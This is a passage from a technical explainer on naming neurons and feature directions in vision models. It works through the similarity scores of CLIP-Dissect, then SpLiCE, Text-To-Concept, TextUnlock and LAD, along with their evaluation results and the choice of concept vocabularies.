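CLIP-Dissect avoids both outlines and captions, because CLIP can score any image for any word. Oikarinen and Weng start with a set of N unlabelled probing images and a vocabulary of M words, which they can choose independently of each other. CLIP's encoders fill a matrix P with one row per image and one column per word,

P_ij = E_I(x_i) · E_T(t_j),

so each entry is the similarity between an image and a word. The same images then go through the network under study. For neuron k, this gives the activation vector q_k, which has one number per image. The neuron's label is the word whose column in P is most similar to q_k.

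The result depends heavily on how one measures similarity. The obvious choice is the cosine between word m's column, P_m, and the activation vector,

cos(P_m, q_k) = P_m · q_k / (‖P_m‖ ‖q_k‖).

It works badly, probably because it gives too much weight to images that barely activate the neuron. Most probing images don't show what the neuron detects, and together they can outweigh the few that do. (Label-free CBM uses a variant that cubes the values first, which makes the highest ones count for more.)

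Weighted pointwise mutual information (WPMI) looks only at the set B_k of images that activate the neuron most. It's the same score that MILAN uses, but CLIP-Dissect calculates it directly from P, without training anything:

WPMI = Σ log p(t | x) − λ log p(t), summed over the images x in B_k.

Here p(t | x) is the word's share after a softmax over the vocabulary, as in the earlier zebra example. The product of these shares over B_k is the probability that t describes the whole set. CLIP-Dissect estimates p(t) by averaging this product over all neurons in the layer.

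WPMI needs a fixed size for B_k, although one neuron may have ten relevant images and another a hundred. SoftWPMI instead gives each image a probability s(x) of belonging to the set:

SoftWPMI = Σ log(1 + s(x)(p(t | x) − 1)) − λ log p(t), summed over all probing images.

An image contributes log p(t | x), as in WPMI, when s(x) is 1, and log 1, which is zero, when s(x) is 0. Oikarinen and Weng set s(x) to 0.998 for the image with the highest activation, lower it steadily to 0.97 for the hundredth, and use 0 for the rest. They set λ to 1.

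### Four photographs and two words

Suppose the probing set has four photographs, the vocabulary has two words, and the neuron responds mainly to stripes. All the numbers are invented. The softmax multiplies the inner products by 10, as CLIP-Dissect does.

| Image | Activation | Inner product, "striped" | Inner product, "animal" | Share, "striped" | Share, "animal" | s(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
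| Zebra | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.622 | 0.378 | 0.998 |
| Tiger | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.622 | 0.378 | 0.97 |
| Horse | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.119 | 0.881 | 0 |
| Sheep | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.119 | 0.881 | 0 |

The cosine is 0.96 for "animal" and 0.93 for "striped", so cosine similarity picks "animal". The neuron is at least half active on every photograph, and "animal" fits every photograph equally well.

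For SoftWPMI, only the zebra and the tiger count. For "striped", the zebra's factor is 1 + 0.998 × (0.622 − 1) = 0.623 and the tiger's is 0.634, with a product of 0.395. For "animal", the factors are 0.379 and 0.396, with a product of 0.150, so "striped" is already ahead.

The last term also requires the other neurons in the layer. Suppose there is just one, and its top images are the horse and the sheep, in that order. The same calculation for that neuron gives 0.018 for "striped" and 0.779 for "animal". Averaging the two neurons gives p(striped) = 0.206 and p(animal) = 0.465. The final scores for the first neuron are

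striped: log 0.395 − log 0.206 = 0.65
animal: log 0.150 − log 0.465 = −1.13.

The correction widens the lead of "striped", because "animal" also describes the other neuron.

The soft membership also limits how much a stray image can lower a word's score. If the tiger image were replaced by a plain grey wall with a share of 0.0001 for "striped", WPMI would add log 0.0001, or −9.2, to the word's score, while SoftWPMI would add about log 0.03, or −3.5. In a vocabulary of 20,000 words, each word's share is usually tiny, and the top image then has about 15 times as much influence as the hundredth.

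### How well it worked

Oikarinen and Weng measured accuracy on output neurons because each is trained to detect a known class. Their most direct comparison with Network Dissection used a ResNet-18 classifier trained on the scene collection Places365. Of its 365 classes, 267 have names that appear in Broden. Both methods used Broden's images and words, but only Network Dissection used the labels on the images. CLIP-Dissect gave the exact class name for 155 of the 267 corresponding neurons (58.05 per cent), and Network Dissection did so for 117 (43.82 per cent).

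Another test compared the similarity functions on ResNet-50, with the 1,000 ImageNet class names as the vocabulary and ImageNet's validation images for probing. SoftWPMI named 95 per cent of the output neurons correctly, WPMI 87 per cent and cosine 16 per cent. With ordinary English words as the vocabulary, exact matches are too strict a test, so Oikarinen and Weng measured how close the labels were in meaning to the class names. CLIP-Dissect's labels were closer than those of Network Dissection and MILAN, and a larger vocabulary brought them closer still.

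CLIP-Dissect is also fast. It labelled five layers of ResNet-50 in 3 minutes 50 seconds, compared with about 55 minutes for MILAN, more than 4 hours for Network Dissection and well over 14 hours for compositional explanations on the same hardware.

Hidden neurons have no known names, so people had to judge their labels. Two evaluators looked at 500 randomly chosen neurons, 50 from each of five layers in each of two networks. For each neuron, they saw the ten images that activated it most and answered whether the label matched: "yes" (1), "maybe" (0.5) or "no" (0). The average was 0.655. Oikarinen and Weng describe this as a good match for 65.5 per cent of the neurons, but the same average could come from a majority of "maybe" answers. Scores ranged from 0.41 in one middle layer to above 0.8 in the first layers. In a later crowd-sourced study, labels averaged 3.57 on a five-point scale, but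 raters were rather generous, since they gave random words an average of 2.61.

### From output neurons to hidden ones

Output neurons are useful for ruling methods out. Cosine similarity failed on 84 per cent of them, so there is no reason to trust it on neurons that are harder to name. Success is weaker evidence, because output neurons are unusually easy. Each has a single intended concept whose name is in the vocabulary, and that name is nearly always a word for an object or a scene, which CLIP handles best. A hidden neuron may respond to several unrelated things, or to a texture or edge with no common name. Oikarinen and Weng also tuned WPMI's settings on ResNet-50's output neurons, so its score there is somewhat inflated.

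The "true" name of an output neuron is the class it was intended to detect, which may differ from what activates it. Ghorbani and colleagues found that a classifier's decision for "basketball" may depend more on jerseys than on the ball. The accuracy test would count the label "jersey" as an error, although an analyst would learn more about the network from it than from "basketball".

When CLIP-Dissect mislabels neurons in early hidden layers, it tends to name something that has a visual feature instead of the feature itself. It labelled one first-layer neuron "zebra" when it probably detects stripes, and another "underwater" when it probably detects blue. Its label for a neuron that responds to white backgrounds did not mention the background. CLIP-Dissect averages a neuron's activity over all positions in an image, so it cannot tell whether the neuron responds to the background or to the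 object in front of it. Network Dissection's outlines contain this information.

Another experiment suggests that CLIP-Dissect can identify concepts that are missing from the probing images. Oikarinen and Weng probed ResNet-50's output neurons with CIFAR-100, which has no pictures of dogs or birds. CLIP-Dissect identified the exact breed for 46 of 118 dog neurons and the exact species for 22 of 59 bird neurons. It labelled the little blue heron neuron correctly from pictures such as dolphins and dinosaurs, presumably because these slightly resembled herons in both CLIP's and ResNet-50's representations. If a hidden neuron were labelled "heron" based on such pictures, a person checking the label against them would probably reject it.

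One test evaluates neuron labels in the last hidden layer without human judges. For each image, Oikarinen and Weng found the hidden neuron that contributed most to the predicted class, then guessed the class whose name was closest to that neuron's label. They were right for 10.3 per cent of images with CLIP-Dissect's labels, 3.4 per cent with Network Dissection's and 2.3 per cent with MILAN's. A high score is unlikely even with accurate labels, because the most influential neuron often detects something other than the class itself. All three methods labelled the same network, so the differences in score must come from the labels.

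### Explaining more than the strongest activations

SoftWPMI's example neuron got the label "striped", which leaves out its moderate response to horses and sheep. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much such omissions matter. They set each neuron of ResNet-50 to zero in turn and recorded how the network's accuracy and loss changed on every validation image. The 100 images with the highest activations, which are all that CLIP-Dissect uses, accounted for only 1.5 per cent of a neuron's total effect, though this is over seven times their share of the images. The top tenth of images accounted for only 31 per cent.

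A linear explanation predicts a neuron's activation for any image using a weighted sum of concepts, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat. In the four-photograph example, 0.55 × animal + 0.40 × striped predicts 0.95 for the zebra and tiger and 0.55 for the horse and sheep. The real activations are 1.0 for the zebra, 0.9 for the tiger, 0.6 for the horse and 0.5 for the sheep.

To find the weights, Oikarinen and Weng first estimate the probability that each concept is present in each image. They use SigLIP, a relative of CLIP that is trained on each image-text pair separately, so one image can score highly for several words. A regression with a sparsity penalty then produces a shortlist of concepts, and a greedy search adds them one at a time until another no longer helps enough. The final explanation has at most ten concepts. One neuron in ResNet-50 responded strongly to snow and skiing and more weakly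 to dogs, but methods that looked only at the images that activated it most missed the dogs.

They tested each explanation by simulation, using a second SigLIP model to predict the neuron's activations on 10,000 new images from the explanation. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations. In ResNet-50's last hidden layer, linear explanations averaged 0.38, CLIP-Dissect 0.19, Network Dissection 0.12 and MILAN 0.09. Part of this lead comes from using more words. When Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues later restricted linear explanations to a single word, the score fell to 0.24, still higher than CLIP-Dissect's.

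A stricter test replaces the neuron's activation with the predicted one and measures how much the network's loss changes. A perfect explanation scores 1, and using the neuron's average activation scores 0. Linear explanations scored 0.07 and CLIP-Dissect 0.02, so by this measure even the better method captures only a small part of what the neurons do.

### Language models that write and test names

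Describe-and-Dissect, described in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024), labels neurons without a word list. It first crops the regions of the probing images where the neuron is active and adds these crops to the image set. An image-captioning model describes the images with the highest activations, and a language model condenses the captions into a few candidate labels, such as "swimming shark". To test the candidates on images that weren't used to suggest them, an image generator creates new images of each one, and the method keeps the candidate whose images best activate the neuron.

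MAIA (Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent, 2024) lets the language model choose the experiments. The model can look at the images that activate a neuron most, generate new ones, and edit existing ones. For instance, it could remove the stripes from a zebra photograph and see whether the activation falls. This would separate "striped" from "zebra", which a fixed set of photographs isn't guaranteed to do. The experiments are expensive, though. Oikarinen and colleagues paid about $65 to describe 100 neurons in ResNet-50, including repeat runs for about ten that got no description the first time. At that rate, describing the 2,048 neurons in the network's last hidden layer would cost over $1,300.

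In a 2025 comparison of methods for matching words to neurons, crowd workers marked which images contained a named concept, and their answers were correlated with a neuron's activations. The images came from the whole range of activations rather than only the top. The study covered 100 random neurons in ResNet-50 and 100 in a vision transformer, and each method could assign one concept per neuron.

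| Method | Where the name comes from | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | Word that best predicts all activations | 0.195 |
| CLIP-Dissect | Word that best fits the top 100 images | 0.160 |
| MAIA | Language model that runs experiments | 0.125 |
| INVERT | Class label that best separates high from low activations | 0.122 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | Language model's summary of captions | 0.120 |

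The newer methods based on language models did no better than choosing from a list. Oikarinen and colleagues think these methods produce overly specific descriptions because they focus on the images that activate a neuron most, and that the quality of the descriptions varies more from neuron to neuron. They expect the methods to do better on sparse autoencoder latents, which tend to have a single meaning.

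Some of the ranking depends on how the study combined the crowd's answers. Half of the results behind these averages use SigLIP to correct for careless workers, and the winning method also uses SigLIP. Without that correction, Linear Explanations still came first on both networks, but Describe-and-Dissect slightly outscored CLIP-Dissect on ResNet-50. The researchers who ran the study helped create three of the five methods, including the top two.

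*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) lets a language model improve its guesses about a neuron over several rounds. It starts with ten ImageNet class names, five that activate the neuron strongly and five chosen at random. In each round, the language model proposes a new concept based on the scores so far, an image generator makes five pictures of it, and the neuron's average activation on those pictures is the concept's score. After ten rounds, the language model also proposes a broader summary. For one neuron, early candidates such as "pool table" and "dumbbell" led to "weightlifting", which scored higher than either. On average, the language model proposed the highest-scoring name for 25 per cent of neurons, and for the rest, the best name was a class name from the initial list.

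The benchmark from *CoSy* (2024) generates pictures of the concept named for a neuron and compares the neuron's response to them with its response to control images. On this benchmark, LINE scored 0.95 out of 1, CLIP-Dissect 0.84 and Describe-and-Dissect 0.76. LINE used the same image generator as the benchmark, so it was in effect tuned on the kind of images used to test it. With a different generator, its score fell but stayed above the others.

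The methods scored much closer together in a check on real images, which correlated activations with SigLIP's scores for each label. LINE averaged about 0.05, Describe-and-Dissect 0.04 and CLIP-Dissect 0.02. A software bug affecting the two transformer networks lowered Describe-and-Dissect's average. On the other four networks, it did about as well as LINE. The comparison left out Linear Explanations, so it doesn't show which method is now the best.

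Zaigrajew and colleagues also used an image editor to remove the named object from photographs. Removing the volcano and the steam train reduced the activations of the two neurons named after them nearly to zero, which is more direct evidence for those names than a correlation. In other cases, the editor failed to remove the object or left visible traces, and it is hard to distinguish a failed edit from a wrong label. LINE also tends to focus on one meaning of a polysemantic neuron and miss the others. It can only confirm concepts that the generator can draw, which seriously limits its use for medical scans and satellite images.

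## Matching words to directions in feature space

A dictionary direction is a vector, and CLIP also turns words into vectors. If both lie in the same space, an analyst can compare them directly instead of collecting the images that activate each latent. The comparison takes little compute and doesn't depend on a choice of probing images, but it assumes that the word nearest to a direction is the right name for it.

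### Naming the latents of a CLIP dictionary

The assumption is most plausible for a dictionary of CLIP's own image vectors. Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, trained a sparse autoencoder on the vectors that CLIP computes for CC3M, a collection of captioned images from the web. They did not use the captions. In their main experiments, CLIP's image vectors have 1,024 coordinates and the SAE has 8,192 latents. If p is the dictionary direction of a latent, its name is the word v in the vocabulary with the highest value of

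cos(p, E_T(v)).

The printed formula has "arg min", but the text describes choosing the closest word, which has the maximum cosine similarity. The vocabulary is a list of 20,000 common English words, as in CLIP-Dissect, so naming every direction in the dictionary requires about 164 million cosine similarities and no images.

The reasoning is that when only one latent is active, the SAE's output points along that latent's direction. The direction therefore represents an imaginary image containing only one concept, and CLIP's training places an image close to its caption. But real photographs usually activate several latents at once, so p may be unlike any vector CLIP computes for a real image.

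The latents whose directions were closest to their names included "turquoise", "striped", "fog" and "smiling". The images that most activated a latent named "asleep" showed several sleeping species, even in datasets that the SAE had not trained on. To find out how typical such cases were, Rao and colleagues ranked the latents by the cosine similarity between each latent's direction and its name. They drew five at random from the top 2,000, five from the middle and five from the bottom 2,000. For each latent, 22 participants recruited internally saw 12 of the images that activated it most strongly and rated, from 1 to 5, whether the images shared a concept and whether the name described it. The participants also rated nine of CLIP's own neurons, named with CLIP-Dissect.

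The SAE latents scored significantly higher for consistency than the neurons, and their names were generally more accurate. Latents with a low cosine were also less consistent, so many of them seem to lack a recognisable concept, not just a suitable word. An analyst can therefore treat a low cosine as a warning. But this result comes from 15 latents out of 8,192. The comparison with neurons also changed both the units and the naming method, so it doesn't show that comparing vectors produces better names than matching activations.

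A test on SUNAttributes, a collection of scene photographs with 102 labelled attributes, was less favourable. Rao and colleagues used the attributes as the vocabulary and measured the overlap between the predicted and true attributes of each image, as a share of all attributes in either set. The named latents scored 18.3 per cent, compared with 22.0 per cent when CLIP scored each attribute directly, without an SAE. When the attributes are known in advance, the SAE may not improve on CLIP's own scores.

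### When the right word is missing

Some latents had consistent images but a poor name, which can happen when the vocabulary lacks the right word. Rao and colleagues found two latents that were both named "bridges", although one responded to arch bridges and the other to suspension bridges. When they added "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge" to the vocabulary, each latent got the correct phrase. When they instead removed "bridges", the latents were named "prague" and "lisbon", which have a prominent arch bridge and a prominent suspension bridge respectively, but these names don't tell a reader that the latents respond to bridges.

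Rao and colleagues also used the latents as concepts in a bottleneck model, training a linear classifier on the latents' activations. They used the same SAE for all four datasets. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the ResNet-50 version of CLIP.

| Classifier | ImageNet | Places365 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues | 72.9 | 53.5 | 87.6 | 67.5 |
| Label-free CBM | 67.5 | 49.0 | 86.4 | 65.1 |
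| Best other bottleneck model in the comparison | 72.2 | 52.7 | 87.9 | 69.1 |
| Linear classifier on CLIP's unnamed features | 73.3 | 53.4 | 88.7 | 70.3 |

With a larger CLIP model, the method beat the other bottleneck models on all four datasets. These results show that the latents preserve most of the information in CLIP's features, but not that their names are correct. The classifier uses only the activations, so shuffling the names would not change its accuracy.

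Another experiment does depend on the names. In the Waterbirds training set, every land bird has land behind it and every water bird has water. Rao and colleagues trained a classifier on these images with five concepts per class, then used the concepts' names to sort them into birds and non-birds. The birds were "sparrow", "parrot", "crow", "gull" and "ducks", and the rest were "forest", "beach", "canoeing", "landing" and the meaningless "clic". Keeping only the bird concepts raised accuracy on land birds in front of water from 71.3 to 86.6 per cent, and on water birds in front of land from 57.5 to 71.3 per cent. Keeping only the other concepts reduced both to below 29 per cent. At least some of the ten names must therefore have been accurate enough to separate birds from backgrounds.

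### Writing an image as a sum of words

SpLiCE (Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings) leaves no directions to name, because its dictionary consists of word vectors. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, used 15,000 words and two-word phrases from image captions. SpLiCE keeps this dictionary fixed, whereas Discover-then-Name learns one, as *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* points out. For an image with vector z, SpLiCE looks for weights w that minimise

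‖Cw − z‖² + 2λ Σ wᵢ, with every wᵢ ≥ 0,

where each column of C is the vector of one word. The result explains a single image, typically with 5 to 20 words. Bhalla and colleagues rule out negative weights because most concepts have no natural opposite. "Day" minus something might mean "night", but nobody can say what the negative of "tiger" would be.

The following made-up example has a photograph of a dog on a beach, with the vector (0.8, 0, 0.6), and λ = 0.2.

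| Word | Word vector | Cosine with the image | Weight in SpLiCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 0, 0) | 0.80 | 0.6 |
| puppy | (0.96, 0.28, 0) | 0.77 | 0 |
| beach | (0, 0, 1) | 0.60 | 0.4 |

Ranking words by cosine puts "puppy" second, although it mostly repeats "dog", so a list of the top two words would omit "beach". SpLiCE's weights give the reconstruction (0.6, 0, 0.4), which leaves a remainder of (0.2, 0, 0.2). Adding another word can lower the total only if the word's inner product with this remainder is greater than λ. For "puppy", the inner product is 0.96 × 0.2 ≈ 0.19, just below λ = 0.2, so "puppy" gets no weight. For "dog" and "beach", it is exactly 0.2, so the gain from slightly increasing either weight equals the extra penalty.

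If "dog" were missing from the vocabulary, "puppy" would get a weight of 0.57 and "beach" would stay at 0.4. The explanation would then describe an adult dog as a puppy, but it would look just as reliable.

### The gap between images and text

In practice, this calculation doesn't work on CLIP's raw vectors, because image and text vectors occupy different regions of the shared space. Bhalla and colleagues measured this on MSCOCO, a collection of captioned photographs. The average cosine was about 0.3 between two photographs and between two captions, but about zero between a photograph and a caption. So image vectors share a component that text vectors lack, and vice versa. A sum of word vectors with non-negative weights cannot cancel the component that the word vectors share, so it can never come close to an image vector.

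To correct for the offset between image and word vectors, SpLiCE subtracts the average image vector from each image vector and the average word vector from each word vector, then rescales the results to length one. When Bhalla and colleagues left this step out, the decompositions were less accurate at classifying images and reconstructing their vectors, and they matched human captions less closely. The correction brings the two groups of vectors together as a whole, but it doesn't guarantee that the direction for stripes in images lines up with the word "striped".

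The gap between image and word vectors affects nearest-word naming less. For a given direction, subtracting the average word vector lowers every word's inner product by the same amount, so the ranking can change only when the vectors are rescaled. Subtracting the average image vector has a larger effect because it lowers the inner product more for words that fit almost any photograph. Discover-then-Name compares the uncorrected vectors. Their cosines can still rank words, but even a correct name may have a low cosine, so it is hard to choose a cut-off below which a latent should stay unnamed.

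### How much of an image the words capture

Bhalla and colleagues rebuilt each image vector from 20 to 35 words, then classified the images by comparing the rebuilt vectors with the class names. Accuracy was the same as with the original vectors on STL10, but fell from 67 to 66 per cent on SUN397, from 90 to 86 per cent on Caltech101, and from 92 to 83 per cent on VOC 2007.

However, the rebuilt vectors did not closely match the originals in direction. By cosine similarity, the word dictionary was often no better than a dictionary of random vectors. Bhalla and colleagues believe that the missing part is mostly non-semantic noise. Their accuracy test cannot establish this, because it compares images only with text vectors and so can't detect losses in directions orthogonal to every text vector. At least some of the missing part is meaningful. Accuracy on ImageNet improved significantly when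 they added the class names to the vocabulary, since species such as the red-breasted merganser are hard to describe in one or two words.

The words can still reveal facts about a dataset. SpLiCE gave "swimwear" and "bra" high weights for the class "woman" in CIFAR-100, while the most common clothing concepts for "man" were "uniform", "tuxedo" and "apparel". A manual check found that at least 70 of the 600 images showed women in bikinis or underwear, or partly undressed. But "doll" was the seventh most common concept for ImageNet's photographs of kimonos, although they all show real people. Bhalla and colleagues attribute this to a bias in CLIP. The word is therefore misleading for someone studying the photographs or another vision model, although it is informative about CLIP.

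Removing a word is a more direct test of whether it is accurate. Bhalla and colleagues did this for photographs of faces by setting the weights for "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero. Accuracy at detecting glasses fell from 88 to 69 per cent, while accuracy at classifying gender fell only from 97 to 96 per cent. The remaining accuracy at detecting glasses suggests that other words still carried some information about them.

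### Mapping another model into CLIP's space

An ordinary image classifier has no text encoder, and its feature vectors may not even have the same length as CLIP's. Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, learn a linear map between the two spaces. They pass the ImageNet training images through both models and find the matrix W and offset b that minimise the average of

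‖Wᵀf(x) + b − E_I(x)‖²,

where f(x) is the other model's feature vector for image x and E_I(x) is CLIP's. This requires no labels or captions, and both models stay unchanged. An analyst can then compare the mapped features with CLIP's vector for any text, such as "red food" or "in a tree".

The map also turns a word into a direction in the other model's own feature space. If t is the text vector, then

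(Wᵀf(x)) · t = f(x) · (Wt),

so Wt plays the role of a concept activation vector, but without any example photographs. Moayeri and colleagues restrict themselves to linear maps because a more flexible function could change the meaning of the features.

One test of the map was whether models trained only on ImageNet could recognise categories from their names. Even some models trained on images without class labels sorted 85 per cent of images correctly into 17 broad categories, such as insects and carnivores. Most models also recognised colours better than the CLIP model that supplied the text vectors. These results are good evidence that the features contain information of their own and that the map doesn't simply reproduce CLIP's classifications.

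Most models did only slightly better than chance on handwritten digits and other characters. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that the models may not have learned what distinguishes digits, because this is of little use for understanding ImageNet photographs. The map was fitted to the same photographs, so it may also have discarded information about digits that the features did contain.

Moayeri and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, naming vectors without a fixed word list. They took the weight vector of each class from three ImageNet classifiers, mapped it into CLIP's space, and used GPT-2, a language model, guided by CLIP, to produce one word for it. Crowd workers judged the word relevant to images of the class in 92 to 95 per cent of cases. However, class vectors are much easier to name than most directions, for the same reason that output neurons are easier to name than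 hidden ones. "Relevant" is also a lenient standard, since workers might accept "grass" for a picture of a zebra.

### Names that come from CLIP

A linear map can attribute concepts to a model that doesn't represent them. Suppose a classifier has a direction for zebras but none for stripes. In CLIP's space, the average vector of zebra photographs contains a "striped" component. Since the map is fitted to predict CLIP's vectors as closely as possible, it sends the classifier's zebra direction to something near that average, and the word "striped" gets a high score for zebras. A photograph of a striped shirt would expose the mistake, because its score for "striped" would stay low.

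The map can also miss concepts that the model represents. ResNet-50 has 2,048 features and the version of CLIP used here has 512, so at least 1,536 dimensions of ResNet-50's space have no effect on the mapped vector. The map cannot match any word to a direction that lies entirely in those dimensions.

Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis (2025), in *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models*, object more broadly that an explanation that relies on CLIP describes another model using CLIP's measure of similarity. It may also import CLIP's known weaknesses, such as its tendency to be misled by writing in an image. They also object that mapping features into CLIP's space does not take into account the classifier's own predictions.

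Their alternative, TextUnlock, replaces CLIP with a text encoder that has learned from text alone. A small neural network maps a classifier's feature vector f to a vector f̃ in the text encoder's space. The text encoder also encodes "an image of a goldfish" and a similar phrase for every other class, which gives one vector uᵢ per class. The inner product sᵢ = f̃ · uᵢ is the new score for class i. Training adjusts the small network to minimise

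−Σ oᵢ log(e^{sᵢ} / Σⱼ e^{sⱼ}),

where oᵢ is the probability that the original classifier assigns to class i. The loss is lowest when the new scores give the same probabilities, including the original's mistakes. Training uses no ground-truth labels, and the classifier and text encoder stay frozen. Across 40 ImageNet classifiers, average accuracy fell by only about 0.2 percentage points. An analyst can then score any other word by taking the inner product of its text vector with f̃.

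### What matching the predictions leaves open

Training can preserve the model's predictions without preserving the reasons for them. The training loss involves only the class scores, and the word scores depend almost entirely on these too. The text encoder produces 1,000 class vectors with 384 coordinates each. If they span the whole space, the class scores determine f̃ completely, and every word's score is a fixed weighted sum of the class scores. Two images with identical class scores must then get identical scores for "fins", even if only one shows a fish's fins.

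The weights in that sum come from the text encoder. "Fins" scores highly for goldfish because the two words have similar meanings in text, whether or not the classifier uses fins. TextUnlock therefore removes CLIP's associations but adds those of another model. Sammani and colleagues report that images of drakes (male ducks) produced "rihanna" and "lyric", because the text encoder associates "drake" more strongly with the musician than with the bird. The African grey, a parrot, produced "ethiopian" and "tanzania". They say these words contributed only about 0.01 per cent of the prediction score and that "duck" was still among the top concepts for drakes. They also found far fewer such errors with a concept list designed for ImageNet.

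Their explanation for a photograph of a dumbbell is harder to judge. The top concept was "lift arm on the side", which they connect to a known bias in classifiers trained on photographs of people holding dumbbells. But the text encoder may also associate dumbbells with lifting, so the phrase could appear even for a classifier without this bias. Removing the arm from the photograph and checking whether the original classifier's score falls would help distinguish these two causes.

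Sammani and colleagues also compared the concepts that TextUnlock detected with those that CLIP detected in the same images. The agreement was about 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. This suggests that TextUnlock's words are usually sensible, but it is odd evidence for a method intended to avoid CLIP's view of an image, because perfect agreement would mean that the classifier's explanations were no different from CLIP's.

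### Choosing names before directions

Language-Anchored Decomposition (LAD) assigns names to concept directions as it learns them. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (Akash, Bhusal and colleagues, 2026) starts from the factorisation A ≈ UV that ICE and CRAFT use, where V holds the concept directions and U their strengths at each position of each image. ICE and CRAFT learn both matrices, and a person then names the concepts. LAD fills in U with CLIP's scores for named phrases and learns only V.

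For each class, a language model generates 25 short phrases, such as "pointy ears" and "green eyes" for a cat, and a filter removes any that give away the class name. To score a phrase at a given position, LAD draws a small red circle there and measures CLIP's similarity between the marked image and the phrase. Repeating this over a 7 by 7 grid gives one map per phrase. LAD then finds the non-negative directions V that best rebuild the classifier's features from these maps. For a new image, it keeps V fixed and calculates each phrase's strength from the classifier's features alone, without CLIP. LAD does not change the classifier.

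Akash and colleagues tested the directions with two scores, insertion and deletion. Insertion measures how well the prediction recovers as the most important concepts are added back, and deletion measures how much it worsens when they are removed. Higher is better for both. FACE, a competing method, is a factorisation that also penalises changes to the classifier's predictions. The scores below are for 500 ImageNet classes and a ResNet-34 classifier.

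| Method | Named concepts | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAD | Yes | 0.973 | 0.902 |
| FACE | No | 0.952 | 0.939 |
| CRAFT | No | 0.918 | 0.808 |
| ICE | No | 0.907 | 0.545 |

FACE also did better on deletion for scene photographs. Akash and colleagues attribute this to LAD being limited to named concepts, while FACE can use any direction that affects the prediction, including uninterpretable ones. LAD did better on photographs of the retina, scoring 0.954 for deletion against FACE's 0.863. They suggest that signs of eye disease occupy small, distinct regions that fit named concepts well.

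LAD's names help most when a reader compares images. In several photographs of electric guitars, LAD's concept "maple neck" highlighted the neck in every one, while FACE's leading concept covered a different region in each. Akash and colleagues decided in advance to show the image with the median insertion score for each class, to avoid choosing flattering examples.

The insertion and deletion scores, by contrast, test only the directions. Shuffling the 25 phrases after fitting would leave both scores unchanged. Akash and colleagues show that CLIP's maps influence which directions LAD finds, because the deletion score fell to 0.507 when they learned U as well. But this version also did much worse than CRAFT, which learns U too, so part of the drop may reflect a weak baseline. A stricter control would use maps for phrases from an unrelated class. If the deletion score stayed near 0.9, the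 improvement would come from the spatial patterns in the maps rather than from the words.

LAD is also limited to the phrases that the language model generates. Increasing the number of phrases from 25 to 100 raised the deletion score to 0.956, but a longer list helps only if it includes what the classifier uses. For example, a retinal classifier might learn to recognise the camera that one hospital uses for its sickest patients. A language model prompted for visible signs of disease would probably not include cameras, and LAD could attribute the camera's influence to a clinical phrase such as "drusen-like structures".

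## Choosing the words in a concept vocabulary

Like LAD, CLIP-Dissect depends on its vocabulary. Oikarinen and Weng measured how much the choice of words matters by varying the vocabulary while keeping the network and probing images the same. They used a sentence encoder, which turns phrases into vectors, to measure how close each ImageNet output neuron's label was in meaning to the true class name.

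| Vocabulary | Average similarity to the true name |
|---|---|
| Broden's concepts | 0.420 |
| 3,000 common English words | 0.416 |
| 10,000 common English words | 0.470 |
| 20,000 common English words | 0.526 |
| The 1,000 ImageNet class names | 0.975 |

Longer lists of common words helped, but 1,000 suitable names did far better than 20,000 common words. Nobody knows the right names for hidden neurons in advance, so an analyst has to get the words from another source.

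### Sources of words

| Source | Coverage | Cost | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled datasets such as Broden | About 1,200 concepts | People have to mark each concept in photographs | Whatever the dataset's makers chose to label |
| Common English words | Tens of thousands of words, but few phrases or technical terms | Almost nothing | Everyday writing, including many words for invisible things |
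| Knowledge graphs such as ConceptNet | Everyday words and their relations | Almost nothing | General knowledge rather than appearance |
| Image captions | Things that people mention when they describe pictures | A large captioned collection | Leaves out what people find too obvious to mention |
| Answers from a language model | Even rare species and specialised objects | A few queries per class | Facts about the class that a photograph may not show |
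| Descriptions of the images themselves | What this particular collection shows | Running a multimodal model on many images | What that model notices and can put into words |

Oikarinen, Das and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared two of these sources. They built bottleneck classifiers with concepts from ConceptNet, which links words by relations such as "has a", and with concepts from GPT-3, a language model. On four datasets, the classifiers with GPT-3 concepts were 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points more accurate. On CUB, a dataset of photographs of 200 bird species, the GPT-3 version classified 74 per cent correctly and the ConceptNet version 2 per cent. ConceptNet works well only for fairly common single words, so it had nothing useful on a species such as the groove-billed ani. For "great white shark", Oikarinen and colleagues had to look up "great", "white"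 and "shark" separately.

A language model's information about rare birds comes from text, so it can suggest concepts that aren't visible in a photograph. In *V2C-CBM*, He, Zhu and colleagues (2025) looked at the concepts that LaBo, a bottleneck model based on GPT-3's descriptions of each class, used most for particular classes. For the brambling, a small finch, two of the top three were nearly identical statements that it lives in woods and forests in Europe and Asia. This is true, but nobody can see it in a photograph of the bird. For the polar bear, one of the top three was "very important bear", which gives no visual detail beyond "bear".

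CLIP returns a similarity for any text, so a classifier can compute a score for a phrase about the brambling's habitat. The score may reflect whatever CLIP associates with bramblings, in which case a reader will wrongly think the classifier has detected the habitat.

### Three prompts and five filters

Label-free CBM collects phrases from GPT-3 and tries to remove the bad ones automatically. For each class, it prompts GPT-3 to list the most important features for recognising the class, the things most commonly seen around it, and its superclasses. For "scuba diver", the features included flippers, a wet suit and a diving tank. Each prompt contains two sample answers that stay the same for every dataset, so a new dataset needs only its list of class names. Oikarinen and colleagues run each prompt twice and pool the results, because GPT-3's answers vary. For CUB, they used only the prompt about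 features.

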